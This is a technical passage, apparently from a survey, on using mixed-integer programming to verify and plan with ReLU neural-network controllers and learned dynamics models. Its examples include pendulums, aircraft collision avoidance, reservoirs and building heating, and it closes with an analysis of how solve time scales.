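The two-step counterexample given at the start comes from a series of tests by Akintunde and colleagues. They checked whether the angle could be at least ε after n steps, for n from 1 to 8 and ε equal to π/70, π/100, π/200 and π/500. The program became infeasible once n was large enough.

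The counterexample ends with the pendulum at an angle of 0.037 and a velocity of −0.176, so the angle is shrinking. According to the pendulum's equations, the angle would be 0.030 one step later even with no further torque, just below the threshold of π/100 (0.031).

An infeasible result here shows that the angle is below ε at step n, but not that the controller balances the pendulum. A controller that threw the pendulum far to the left would also pass. Proving that the pendulum is close to upright would also require a lower limit on the angle, and proving that it stays there would require checks at later steps.

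### Environments with several possible next states

In the pendulum study, the controller's action fully determined the next state. Akintunde and colleagues (2020) allow a fixed number b of possible next states, so trajectories branch. They write properties in a bounded version of computation tree logic, which can express that a condition holds after k steps on some path or on all paths. The logic also allows nested conditions, such as "whatever the pilot does now, some later response is safe".

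The program encodes "on some path" with binary variables that choose one of the b next states at each step. For "on all paths", it must contain every next state and a copy of the remaining conditions for each, so its size can grow like bᵏ. Plain safety avoids this growth because the opposite of "safe on all paths" is "unsafe on some path", which can use the first encoding.

One example is VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system in which nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, advise a pilot once a second to climb, descend or do neither. The pilot responds with one of three accelerations. The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another aircraft and is descending. The test is whether the height difference can be 100 feet or less after k seconds.

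When the initial descent rate was 22.5 feet per second, the solver found a violation at k = 3. Every second, the system advised the pilot to climb, and the pilot accelerated upwards at a quarter of gravity. After three seconds the aircraft had stopped descending, but the height difference had fallen to 97.7 feet. This was not yet a near collision, because the aircraft were still 22 seconds from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally. When the initial descent rate was 19.5 feet per second, the height difference stayed above 100 feet at all six time steps.

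Akintunde and colleagues compared one program that includes all the pilot's choices with a separate program for each sequence of choices, of which there are 3ᵏ. For the 19.5-feet case, where the solver has to rule out every sequence, the times were:

| Steps k | One program | Separate programs, in turn | Separate programs, eight at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 s | 0.7 s | 0.6 s |
| 2 | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 2.9 s |
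| 3 | 23 s | 26 s | 11 s |
| 4 | over 2 hours | 110 s | 40 s |
| 5 | over 2 hours | 434 s | 146 s |
| 6 | over 2 hours | 2,174 s | 797 s |

At six steps, the single program has only about 4% more constraints than the largest of the 729 separate ones, so its difficulty probably comes from the choices between next states, not its size. Separate programs helped even more when there was a violation to find. With a descent of 28.5 feet per second and k = 5, the single program took 751 seconds. Solving the separate programs in turn took 2.2 seconds because the first one contained a violation. This comparison splits the problem by the pilot's choices, so it is only indirect evidence about splitting a reach-avoid check by time step.

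The proofs cover only the three accelerations in the model, but a real pilot could choose any value in between. Acceleration enters the equations of motion linearly, so a program for plain safety could represent it with one continuous variable per step and cover the whole range.

### Controllers with memory

A recurrent network passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next, so its action can depend on earlier observations. Hosseini and colleagues verify recurrent controllers against linear temporal logic, which describes single trajectories with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In this logic, a reach-avoid property is written as "safe until in the goal, within T steps". It holds if, for at least one i from 0 to T, the state is in the goal at step i and safe at every earlier step.

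The encoding treats the recurrent network's hidden state hₜ like the plant's state xₜ. Each step adds variables for both states and constraints that compute them from xₜ₋₁ and hₜ₋₁, so the program's size grows linearly with the number of steps. Earlier work rewrote the recurrent network as an equivalent feed-forward one, which becomes very large over many steps.

One of their examples shows how much an exact program can gain over simple bounds. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1, which can change at every step, and a memory z that starts at zero and follows

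zₜ = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + zₜ₋₁).

Interval propagation allows the first inner ReLU to be 1 while the second is 0, so its upper bound on z rises by 1 at each step and reaches 3 after three steps. It therefore cannot prove that z is at most 2 at that point. But x₂ − x₁ never exceeds x₁ + x₂ for these inputs, so z is always zero, and the mixed-integer program proves this.

The main speed comparison used the lunar lander from the previous section. The feed-forward rewriting took between 7,972 and 8,649 seconds for five steps, and for six steps it exceeded the 10,000-second limit. The recursive encoding took 78 to 84 seconds for five steps, or 50 to 56 seconds when bounds were first used to remove stable neurons.

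Hosseini and colleagues also tested a pendulum that must eventually swing upright, a cart that must always keep a pole balanced, and groups of two or four agents that must reach landmarks. Propagating bounds did not settle any of the 12 pendulum cases, so they had to use mixed-integer programs. For the agents, they nested the operators to require that one agent eventually reaches a landmark and then stays there. Solving times grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, which went up to nine.

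### Checks without a time limit

The requirements that the pendulum eventually swing up and that the pole always stay balanced have no deadline. No algorithm can decide such properties for every closed loop. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* for the question of whether a loop ever reaches a target set.

Schilling and Zimmermann use two-counter machines, which are programs with numbered lines and two whole-number counters. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops. No algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it eventually stops, which has been known since the 1960s. Schilling and Zimmermann build a ReLU controller that takes the line number and the two counters as input and outputs their values after one more instruction. The plant copies this output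 into the state. If the target set consists of the states at the "stop" line, the loop reaches it exactly when the machine stops. An algorithm that could decide whether every such loop reaches its target would therefore also solve the problem for the machines, so no such algorithm exists. This holds even with a single starting state, three state variables and six hidden layers.

This works only if the counters are whole numbers. The network must detect whether the line number p equals a given line ℓ. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1, but ReLU(1 − ReLU(p − ℓ) − ReLU(ℓ − p)) equals 1 when p = ℓ and 0 at every other whole number, and its values in between do not matter. In *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (2021), the journal version of the aircraft study, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues had earlier argued that the problem is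 undecidable, but Hosseini and colleagues point out that the proof builds a discontinuous step function from ReLUs, which is impossible.

The problem is undecidable in general even when the state is bounded, like a pendulum's angle, rather than unbounded, like a counter. Schilling and Zimmermann cite a 1991 result by Siegelmann and Sontag, who proved undecidability for networks whose units are clipped between 0 and 1.

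One partial method is to check T = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which will eventually find a reachable target, given enough computing time, but will never end if the target is unreachable. Akintunde and colleagues' 2018 paper describes a fixed-point test that can end such a search. If the states reachable within n + 1 steps are the same as those reachable within n, no new states can appear later, so checking the first n steps is enough. In the small example with x₀ between −1 and 1, the reachable states are −0.5 to 0.5 after one step and again after two, so the system cannot reach 0.6 at any step after the start.

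The test never gives an answer for some simple loops. If a plant starts at 1 and halves its state at every step, it reaches 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each step adds a new state, so the set of reached states has no fixed point, even though the state never reaches 2. Comparing the two sets exactly is also harder than a feasibility check, because it means looking for a state that no earlier trajectory reaches. Akintunde and colleagues' software covers only fixed numbers of steps.

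For "eventually" properties, Hosseini and colleagues look for a lasso, a trajectory that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. The trajectory can then repeat this cycle forever, so the property is false. In the small example, a trajectory from −1 moves to −0.5 and stays there, so it never reaches the goal of −0.15 to 0.35. Adding the equation x₂ = x₁ to the program is enough to find this lasso. With a recurrent controller, the hidden state must repeat too.

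To prove "always" properties, they use invariants, which are sets that the loop cannot leave. They used this method to prove that a cart-pole controller with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons keeps the pole balanced indefinitely in their piecewise-linear model. A controller with a single layer of 16 neurons failed for all four angle limits they tried.

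## Choosing actions by optimising over a learned plant model

In planning, the unrolled program starts from a measured state and leaves out the controller network. The solver instead chooses the actions to minimise a cost.

### The planning program

For a horizon of T steps, the program is:

minimise c(x₁, u₀) + c(x₂, u₁) + … + c(x_T, u_{T−1})

subject to

x₀ = the measured state

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) for t = 0, …, T − 1

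u_min ≤ uₜ ≤ u_max for t = 0, …, T − 1

The line containing f is shorthand for the usual four inequalities per unstable ReLU. The modeller can add linear limits on the states or require x_T to lie in a goal set. The objective pairs each action with the state that follows it, because no action can change the measured state.

The small plant from the earlier sections, x⁺ = 2·ReLU(x + u + 0.5) − 0.5, can serve as an example with its controller removed. Suppose the measured state is 1, actions can range from −1 to 1, and the aim is to bring the state to zero without large actions. With a horizon of two steps and a cost of |x₁| + |x₂| + 0.1|u₀| + 0.1|u₁|, the best plan is u₀ = −1 and u₁ = −0.75, which moves the state to 0.5 and then to 0 at a total cost of 0.675.

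This program needs no binary variables because, from a state of 1, the neuron's pre-activation is never negative: it lies between 0.5 and 2.5 at the first step and between 0 and 6 at the second. From a state of −0.5, the first pre-activation equals u₀, which can have either sign, so the neuron is unstable. The difficulty of the controller's program can therefore change from one moment to the next as the state changes.

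### Linear and quadratic costs

A linear program can minimise an absolute value even though the function is not linear. For each |xₜ|, the modeller adds a variable aₜ with the constraints aₜ ≥ xₜ and aₜ ≥ −xₜ, and puts aₜ in the objective. At the minimum, aₜ equals the larger of xₜ and −xₜ, which is |xₜ|. The method needs no binary variables and also handles penalties that start at a threshold, such as max(0, x − 3). It fails if the objective rewards a large absolute value, such as distance from an obstacle, because the constraints give aₜ no upper bound. That case needs a binary variable to choose the sign.

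Squared penalties turn the program into a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP), which has linear constraints and a quadratic objective. Branch and bound works as before, except that each relaxation is a convex quadratic program instead of a linear one. The choice of penalty also affects the plan, because absolute values penalise one error of 2 as much as two errors of 1, while squares penalise the single error twice as much as the two smaller ones combined.

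### Re-solving at every step

In learned model predictive control, the planner carries out only the first of the T actions, measures the new state and solves the program again. If it carried out all T actions from a single solution, errors in the dynamics network would accumulate.

In the example, the model predicts a state of 0.5 after the first action. Suppose the plant actually reaches 0.6. According to the model, the old plan's next action of −0.75 would now lead to 0.2. Solving again from 0.6 gives −0.85, which should bring the state to zero.

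The horizon usually moves forward with the plant, so every program covers T steps. If the task has a fixed end, the planner can instead cover only the remaining steps, so the programs get smaller as the task goes on.

Re-solving can fail when the states have hard limits. If a disturbance or a model error pushes the plant outside them, or to a state from which no action can keep it inside, the program has no solution and the controller has no action to apply. A common remedy is to allow violations but penalise them heavily, which guarantees that a plan exists, though the plan may still violate the limits.

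### Warm starts and time limits

Successive programs are similar, so the planner can start from the previous plan. It drops the action already applied, adds one at the end and runs the dynamics network forwards from the newly measured state. This gives every later state and the on/off value of every neuron. If the trajectory satisfies the state limits, it is a complete solution, and the planner can supply it to the solver as the first incumbent, which is called a warm start.

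In the example, the remaining action is −0.75. Repeating it for the added step gives the states 0.2 and −0.5 from the measured state of 0.6, with an objective value of 0.85. The solver then reduces the objective value to 0.11 with actions of −0.85 and −0.25. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics*, suggest generating the starting plan by random sampling or gradient descent when the model is large, and refining it with a mixed-integer solver.

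A warm start helps the solver discard branches that cannot beat the incumbent, but it does not tighten the relaxations. If the relaxations are loose, the solver may find an excellent plan within a second but need an hour to prove it optimal. A controller can stop the solver earlier, at a time limit or when the gap between the incumbent and the proven bound is small enough. If the incumbent has an objective value of 100 and the lower bound is 80, the gap is 20%. No plan can have a value below 80 under the learned model, but the gap does not measure how well the plan will work on the real plant.

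A controller can also do some of the computation before the measurement arrives. *Real-Time Nonlinear Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control With Horizon-Tail Relaxations* (Nurkanović, 2026) solves a continuous relaxation at the predicted next state and uses it to build an MIQP, leaving only the MIQP to solve once the true state is available. To make the MIQP smaller, the method fixes the integer controls late in the horizon or lets them take fractional values. In a data centre cooling example, this cut the average delay between measurement and action by 94% compared with a leading method, while the total cost differed by less than 1%.

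The integers in that example are controls, such as whether a machine is on, and the plant model is not a ReLU network. Relaxing a control late in the horizon allows plans to include settings that will not be available, whereas doing the same to a ReLU changes the plant's predicted behaviour. The saving may therefore not carry over to programs whose binary variables come from the dynamics network.

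### HD-MILP-Plan

*Nonlinear Hybrid Planning with Deep Net Learned Transition Models* (Say, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Hybrid Deep MILP Planner (HD-MILP-Plan). The planner learns a dynamics network from data, compiles the network into a mixed-integer program and re-solves the program over the remaining steps after every observation. Wu and colleagues later extended the planner and compared it with gradient descent.

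The base encoding uses a single large constant M for all neurons, which makes the relaxation very loose. The strengthened encoding splits each state and action variable into a positive part and a negative part, with a binary variable for its sign. It then limits each neuron's output to the sum of the terms that increase it, which come from positive inputs with positive weights and negative inputs with negative weights.

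For the neuron ReLU(x + u + 0.5) with x = 1 and u = −1, the true output is 0.5. If M is 1,000, the base relaxation allows an output of about 500, while the extra inequality allows at most 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. But if x and u both lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds the neuron's pre-activation between −1.5 and 2.5, and the ordinary triangle relaxation then allows at most 1.25. The extra inequality therefore helps here only because M is too large.

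The tests covered three kinds of task, each with two sizes and two horizons:

| Task | Sizes | Horizons | What makes the plant nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing water from linked reservoirs | 3 or 4 reservoirs | 10 or 20 steps | Evaporation |
| Heating a building | 3 or 6 rooms | 10 or 20 steps | Heat flow between rooms |
| Moving across a square | 8 by 8 or 10 by 10 | 8 or 10 steps | Slipping near the centre |

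All the objectives are sums of absolute values and threshold penalties, so they add no binary variables. For each reservoir, the penalty is 0.1 per unit of distance from the middle of the desired range, 100 per unit below the range and 5 per unit above it.

Wu and colleagues trained each network on 100,000 transitions from random exploration and kept the size that predicted best. One hidden layer was best for the reservoirs and the heating; a second nearly doubled the squared error for the reservoirs and multiplied it by about 145 for the heating. Two layers were best for navigation, with about a fifth of the error of one layer. Each layer also received the outputs of all earlier layers directly, so the linear parts of the dynamics did not have to pass through ReLUs.

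In 10 of the 12 problems, HD-MILP-Plan and the gradient planner both did significantly better than hand-written rules. On the reservoirs, HD-MILP-Plan raised the reward by an average of 15%. With three heated rooms, it did about as well as the rule, which was already close to the best possible. With six rooms, it did better because it accounted for the heat flow between them. In the navigation task, the rule sent the agent straight towards the goal, but the agent slipped in the centre and ran out of steps. The optimised plans went around the slippery region.

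Strengthening the encoding helped mainly with the deeper network. In Say and colleagues' tests, it made the navigation problems much faster to solve and the reservoir problems moderately faster, but had no effect on heating. Wu and colleagues combined it with preprocessing that tightened the ranges of the states and actions. The preprocessing saved time overall for the two-layer navigation model but added time for the one-layer models.

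Say and colleagues also tried setting the smallest 15% of the weights to zero. This removes very small coefficients, which can cause trouble for solvers, but does not remove any binary variables. Eleven of the 12 problems became faster to solve, by up to 80%. The plans were equally good for heating and navigation, and less than 5% worse for the reservoirs.

On the four-reservoir problems, HD-MILP-Plan did worse than the gradient planner, although its plans were better according to the learned model. Its plans spread the water over several reservoirs to gain reward, but the network's predictions were slightly wrong, so the real water levels crossed the safety thresholds and incurred penalties. An exact optimiser is prone to this kind of failure because the penalty begins only at the threshold. The best plan under the model may therefore go right up to the threshold, where a small prediction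 error is enough to cross it.

### Planning by gradient descent

The gradient planner, TF-Plan, uses the same unrolled dynamics network but no binary variables. It starts from many random action sequences, repeatedly adjusts them in parallel on a graphics processor using the gradient of the total reward, and returns the best one. Because the reward is not concave in the actions, the search can get stuck at a local optimum, and it provides no bound on how much better another plan might be. TF-Plan also does not enforce goal constraints, and it guarantees only that the first action is within its limits.

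Wu and colleagues gave the mixed-integer solver one hour per problem. Overall, TF-Plan's plans were worse than the optimal ones but better than those from stopping the solver at a 20% gap. TF-Plan was much faster than the solver on navigation, about equally fast on heating and slightly slower on the reservoirs. The time comparison is only rough because the solver ran on a laptop and TF-Plan on a graphics processor.

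HD-MILP-Plan produced the best plans on two of three larger problems: ten reservoirs over 10 and 20 steps, and a 60-room building over two steps. The building's network had 256 hidden neurons, which required up to 512 binary variables over the two steps. On the third problem, a navigation task with 20 smaller moves, the solver sometimes found no feasible plan in time, and the agent stayed where it was. TF-Plan beat the hand-written rule on all three problems.

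Say (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Planning with Learned Neural Network Transition Models*, combined branch and bound with gradient descent. Branch and bound pauses after every 1,000 relaxations, and less often once it has an incumbent. Gradient descent then starts from the actions in those relaxations and searches for better ones, with penalties for violating constraints. The result determines which neurons are on at each step. Fixing all the binary variables to match leaves a linear program, whose solution replaces the incumbent if it is better. If the linear program has no solution, the penalties double for the next attempt. Branch and bound can still prove optimality, because gradient descent only supplies candidate plans.

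Say tested the combined method on 64 problems with required goals, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Within an hour, it found plans for 58 of them: all 24 reservoir problems, all 24 inventory problems and 10 of 16 navigation problems. The mixed-integer solver alone found plans for about 30% of the reservoir problems and none of the others. It used the same big-M constant for every neuron, so tighter constants might have narrowed the difference.

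In a simulator, 55 of the 58 plans also worked under the true dynamics. The other three were navigation plans that missed a goal region one unit wide by less than 0.3. For the navigation plans, Say could also compute a bound from the true equations, and the plans' costs were within 4% of it.

### Keeping a safe action available

*Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, by Tianhao Wei and Changliu Liu, presents MIND-SIS, a method that plans only one step ahead, so its optimisation program contains only one copy of the dynamics network. Among the actions that satisfy a safety constraint, MIND-SIS chooses the one whose predicted next state is closest to a reference state. Measuring this distance with absolute values gives an MILP, and using straight-line distance gives an MIQP.

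The plant was a simulated vehicle with four state variables and two controls. Without the safety constraint, the solver took an average of 0.36 seconds per action for a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons and 0.84 seconds for one with two layers of 100. A network with three layers of 50 took 1.24 seconds, even though it had 50 fewer neurons than the two-layer network of 200. In a separate scaling test, two layers of 100 took 1.65 seconds, so these times are not precise.

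For the network with 100 neurons, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Method | Average tracking error | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | below 0.00000001 | 0.364 s |
| Best of 1,000 random actions | 0.129 | 0.021 s |
| Best of 10,000 random actions | 0.041 | 0.209 s |
| Best of 100,000 random actions | 0.012 | 2.084 s |
| Ipopt, a local nonlinear solver | 1.871 | 0.032 s |

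Wei and Liu generated the reference trajectories by running the same network, so an error of zero was always achievable. They also simulated the results with this network instead of the original vehicle equations. The comparison therefore shows that the solver finds the optimum, but not how much a real vehicle would gain. If the network's prediction error is larger than 0.04, choosing among 10,000 random actions might work just as well.

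Planning one step ahead is risky if the safety constraint depends only on distance. A car can be far enough from an obstacle to satisfy the constraint but moving too fast to stop in time. By the time the collision falls within the one-step horizon, no action satisfies the constraint.

MIND-SIS avoids this by changing the constraint. It uses a safety index φ, which is at most zero when the state is safe. The obvious choice is φ₀ = d_min − d, where d is the distance to the obstacle and d_min the smallest distance allowed. The new index also includes speed:

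φ = d_min^α − d^α − k·ḋ + β,

where ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes, and α, k and β are adjustable numbers. When the vehicle approaches, ḋ is negative, so φ rises. For example, take α = 2, k = 1, β = 0.1, d_min = 1 and d = 1.5. If the vehicle approaches at a speed of 1, φ is −0.15 and the state counts as safe. At a speed of 2, φ is 0.85, so the vehicle must slow down even though it is still half a unit outside the forbidden distance.

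At each step, the controller must keep the index φ at or below zero, or reduce it at a minimum rate if it is already positive. Because φ is nonlinear, the program uses its slope at the measured state, which makes the constraint linear in the network's output. A safety margin covers the error from this approximation.

The three numbers have to suit the vehicle's limited braking and steering. Wei and Liu choose them with an evolutionary search that samples states, counts those with no safe action and tries to reduce that count to zero. They prove that if the samples are dense enough and each has an action that is safe by a sufficient margin, every state in the region has a safe action. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

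For collision avoidance, they sampled 40,000 states around the obstacle and found an index that left none of them without a safe action. They then ran 100 tasks for each index:

| Safety index | Collision avoidance, tasks completed | Following at a safe distance, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0% | 43% |
| Tuned by hand | 89% | 82% |
| Found by search | 100% | 100% |

The distance-only index failed completely in collision avoidance, partly because of the chosen starting states. The hand-tuned index never allowed a safety violation. It failed only when the solver could find no action that satisfied the constraint. These guarantees hold for the learned model, and Wei and Liu warn that the actions may be unsafe if the real vehicle behaves differently. Li and colleagues use invariant sets to ensure that model predictive control always has a feasible action.

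*Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (Hu and Lan, 2024) enforces a safety constraint without encoding the network exactly. It replaces the network with guaranteed bounds on its output, computed from Bernstein polynomials, and requires safety for the worst state within those bounds. Any action that passes this test is therefore also safe under the network. In the paper's tests, the method was 10 to 100 times faster than a mixed-integer baseline. Its disadvantage is that it can reject actions that are safe under the network, because the worst-case test is stricter.

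### Removing ReLUs before planning

Liu and colleagues make the program easier to solve by simplifying the dynamics network. During training, each neuron can remain a ReLU, become the identity function, or become zero. Only the remaining ReLUs need binary variables.

Trying every combination would be impossible, so training starts with a weighted mixture of the three options (ReLU, identity and zero) at each neuron. Gradient descent adjusts the mixture weights and the network's ordinary weights together. The method then fixes the neurons whose mixtures give the most weight to the identity or zero, trains the rest further and repeats. This produces a series of models with fewer and fewer ReLUs.

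In a test on functions with four linear pieces, a network cut from 576 ReLUs to two still recovered the pieces almost exactly. The option of replacing a ReLU with the identity function matters because ordinary pruning can only delete neurons, which also removes useful linear connections. On a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped object to a target position, Liu and colleagues reduced a network of 768 ReLUs to 36, 24, 18 and 15. At each size, their models gave better control than pruned models with the same number of ReLUs.

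They also tested the method on shaping a rope and on sorting objects by colour, in simulation and with a real robot arm. They trained the sorting model on scenes with two objects but could use it to plan for eight. The objective was the squared distance from the goal, so the programs were MIQPs. The mixed-integer plans consistently scored better under the learned model than those from MPPI, a widely used sampling method. In closed-loop tests, the controller also outperformed PPO and SAC, two standard reinforcement learning methods that had the same amount of interaction with the environment.

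The best closed-loop results came from models of intermediate size. These were slightly less accurate than larger models, but the solver could find better plans with them, and each new measurement corrected some of the prediction errors. Models with too many ReLUs could not be optimised well in the time available, and those with too few predicted too poorly to be useful. Rather than shrinking the model, BaB-ND, the planner of Shen and colleagues, uses a specialised solver to handle larger networks.

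Liu and colleagues obtain the big-M constants by running their training data through the network and recording the range of each pre-activation. These ranges are not valid bounds, but this matters less in planning than in verification. The constants may exclude the best plan, so the solver can no longer prove that its answer is optimal for the full model, but any plan it finds is still a true trajectory of the network.

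The exclusion may even be useful, since it keeps the plan close to conditions the network has seen. Liu and colleagues propose doing this more directly, by adding constraints that keep the plan within regions the training data covers well. This might have helped with the four reservoirs, where the optimiser relied on wrong predictions.

### Scheduling a building's heating and cooling

Slow systems leave more time for the solver. In *Decision-Focused Learning for Neural Network-Constrained Optimization*, Favaro, Toubeau and colleagues (2025) plan the next day's heating and cooling for an office building with five separately controlled zones, modelled in the detailed simulator EnergyPlus. A small ReLU network predicts the temperature in each zone, and the planner minimises the electricity bill plus a quadratic penalty for uncomfortable temperatures. Using this penalty instead of hard temperature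 limits keeps the program feasible during training but makes it an MIQP rather than an MILP.

Favaro and colleagues compared conventional training, which minimises the network's prediction error, with decision-focused training, which adjusts the weights to improve the resulting schedules. The most successful of three decision-focused versions makes small random changes to the weights, solves the planning program with each variant, runs the resulting schedules in the simulator and moves the weights towards the variants that gave better outcomes.

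After decision-focused training, ten test days took 52 to 55 seconds in total with two hidden ReLUs. With five, they took under a minute for two of the versions and just over five minutes for the most successful one. With ten, they took 45 minutes. After conventional training, they took about eight minutes with two ReLUs, nearly nine with five and an hour with ten. A linear model took 57 seconds or just over six minutes, depending on the training, so much of the time for the small networks was probably simulation and other overhead. The slowest network needed only about six minutes per schedule, which is acceptable for a schedule made once a day.

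The daily averages for the two smaller networks, using random changes for the decision-focused training, were:

| Hidden ReLUs | Trained for | Electricity cost | Discomfort penalty | Error in forecast cost | Overall score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Prediction | $41.8 | $32 | $16.8 | $357 |
| 2 | Decisions | $40.9 | $33 | $4.0 | $90 |
| 5 | Prediction | $42.4 | $17 | $21.3 | $513 |
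| 5 | Decisions | $41.1 | $34 | $2.2 | $80 |

The table only partly supports Favaro and colleagues' conclusion that decision-focused training leads to much better decisions. The overall scores match the sum of the electricity cost, the discomfort penalty and the squared forecast error, and almost all the improvement comes from the squared error. With two ReLUs, electricity and discomfort together came to about $74 under either kind of training. With five, they came to $59 under conventional training and $75 under decision-focused training. The more accurate forecasts are still valuable to a building manager who buys electricity a day ahead.

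## How solve time grows with neurons and horizon

The number of variables and constraints in the unrolled program grows in proportion to neurons times horizon, so doubling the horizon doubles the program's size. Solve time can grow far more, because it depends mostly on how many branches the solver has to examine. In pendulum tests by Akintunde and colleagues, going from four steps to eight multiplied the solve time by between 38 and 89.

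### Why the problem is NP-complete

Akintunde and colleagues prove that deciding whether a closed loop can reach a target set in a fixed number of steps is NP-complete, even for one step.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the on/off pattern of the neurons can serve as the proof, because fixing it turns the program into a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. We could also check a starting state by running the networks, but the state might need a great many digits to write down.

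The other half of the argument shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Katz and colleagues encoded 3-SAT in a single ReLU network in 2017. A simple encoding of this kind gives each variable a number between 0 and 1. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only if x is 0 or 1, and for such values 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the example clause is true and 0 if it is false. The controller outputs one expression for each variable and one for each clause, and the plant copies these outputs into its state. The target set requires every variable expression to be 0 and every clause expression to be 1, so the loop can reach it in one step exactly when the formula has a solution. According to Schilling and Zimmermann,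 Sälzer and Lange later repaired some flaws in the 2017 proof, mainly in how it represented real numbers.

The 3-SAT encoding needs a state variable for every variable in the formula, so it does not show that a pendulum with two state variables is hard to verify. A counterexample is quick to check, but proving that none exists may require a very large search tree.

### Most on/off patterns never occur

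N unstable neurons have 2ᴺ on/off patterns, and in the worst case branch and bound has to try them all. The one-step pendulum program has 246 binary variables and so about 10⁷⁴ patterns, yet Gurobi solved it in 0.06 seconds.

Each neuron that the bounds prove stable halves the number of patterns. Many of the remaining patterns are impossible, like ten of the 16 in the two-step example. The dimension of the initial set matters even more. In a single layer that takes two state variables as input, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. A set of m lines divides the plane into at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions, so 246 neurons in one layer could produce at most 30,382 patterns.

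The number of patterns that occur also limits the search. Suppose the solver fixes neurons in order, starting with the first layer of the first step, and discards a branch when its relaxation has no solution. The constraints on the fixed neurons are exact, so a branch survives only if some starting state produces the pattern fixed so far. If R complete patterns occur, each level of the tree has at most R surviving branches, and the solver solves at most about 2NR relaxations. The tree's depth is at most N, and R is the number of leaves that have a solution. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* incorrectly describes the number of regions as the maximum depth. Commercial solvers choose their own branching order, so the limit of 2NR does not apply to them directly.

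The same study counted the regions of networks with two inputs and five layers of 25 neurons, trained on a standard test function:

| Number of on/off patterns | Value |
|---|---|
| All combinations of 125 neurons | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| Upper limit from multiplying the layers' region counts | 4 × 10¹² |
| Rule of thumb, N²/2 | 7,800 |
| Counted, average of five networks | 6,717 |

The rule of thumb comes from Hanin and Rolnick (2019), *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. They prove that for networks with random weights, N neurons and n inputs, the average number of patterns grows at most like Nⁿ/n!, up to a constant factor for each input, whatever the depth. In networks trained to recognise digits, they measured about N²/2 patterns on two-dimensional slices of the input space, and the number changed little during training. To create many patterns, a neuron's pre-activation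 has to cross zero repeatedly as the input varies. This requires large or carefully coordinated weights, which are rare at random initialisation and seem to be rare after training.

The theorem assumes that no two layers share weights. An unrolled program breaks this assumption because it uses the same weights at every time step.

### When repetition multiplies the patterns

Chatziafratis, Panageas and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem*, show how much depends on the weights. Their example is the tent map, which for x between 0 and 1 can be written as

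x⁺ = μx − 2μ·ReLU(x − 0.5).

With μ = 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each step folds the interval in half and stretches it to its original length, so T steps give 2ᵀ linear pieces. The program has one binary variable per step, and all 2ᵀ combinations of their values occur, which is the worst case, even though the plant has only one neuron.

With μ = 1, the state is at most 0.5 after the first step. The neuron is then off at every later step, the state stops changing, and only two patterns occur however long the horizon. The linear programs used for bound tightening prove that the later neurons are stable, so the mixed-integer program needs only one binary variable. Interval propagation does not prove this, because its bounds allow the state to reach 1 after the first step.

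Between these extremes, the number of pieces eventually grows by a factor of about μ per step. Topological entropy measures such growth in general. *Expressivity of Neural Networks via Chaotic Itineraries beyond Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2021) cites the classical result that connects it to the number of rising and falling pieces in a repeatedly applied function. For a ReLU network with at most l layers of m neurons, *Depth-Width Trade-offs for Neural Networks via Topological Entropy* (2020) proves that this entropy is at most l(1 + log₂ m). That bound allows growth by a factor of (2m)ˡ per step, or 1,024 for two layers of 16 neurons, so it is too loose to predict solve times.

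Chatziafratis and colleagues show that, in a system with one state variable, the number of oscillations grows at least as fast as 1.618ᵀ if some trajectory visits three different states and then returns to the first. The tent map with μ = 2 has such a cycle, from 2/9 to 4/9 to 8/9 and back. A good stabilising controller should behave more like the tent map with μ = 1, because such a controller brings trajectories together.

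A small initial set delays the growth but doesn't prevent it. With μ = 2, a starting interval of width 0.001 contains parts of only two or three of the 1,024 pieces after ten steps, but about 1,050 pieces after 20 steps.

### One more time step or a wider layer

Region counts also suggest why an extra time step usually adds more solve time than the same number of neurons added to an existing layer. In a loop with two state variables and one layer of 30 neurons per step, one step has at most 466 regions. The next step can cut each of these into as many as 466 pieces, so eight steps have at most 466⁸, or about 2 × 10²¹. A single layer with the same 240 neurons has at most 28,921 regions, because its neurons only add lines to one plane. Real networks stay far below the eight-step limit, but each extra step can still subdivide every existing region.

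Relaxation error also builds up from step to step. Within one layer, a loose bound on one neuron does not loosen the bounds on the others, because neurons in the same layer do not feed into one another.

The timings in earlier sections are consistent with this. Sosnin and Tsay's controllers with one layer of 60 neurons were all solved over four steps, while 24 of the 100 controllers with six layers of 10 remained unsolved with interval bounds. In the MIND-SIS tests, three layers of 50 neurons took longer than two layers of 100. Neither test compares width directly with horizon. The rule also has exceptions. In the tent map with μ = 1, an extra step adds no unstable neurons.

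### Networks of the same size can differ enormously

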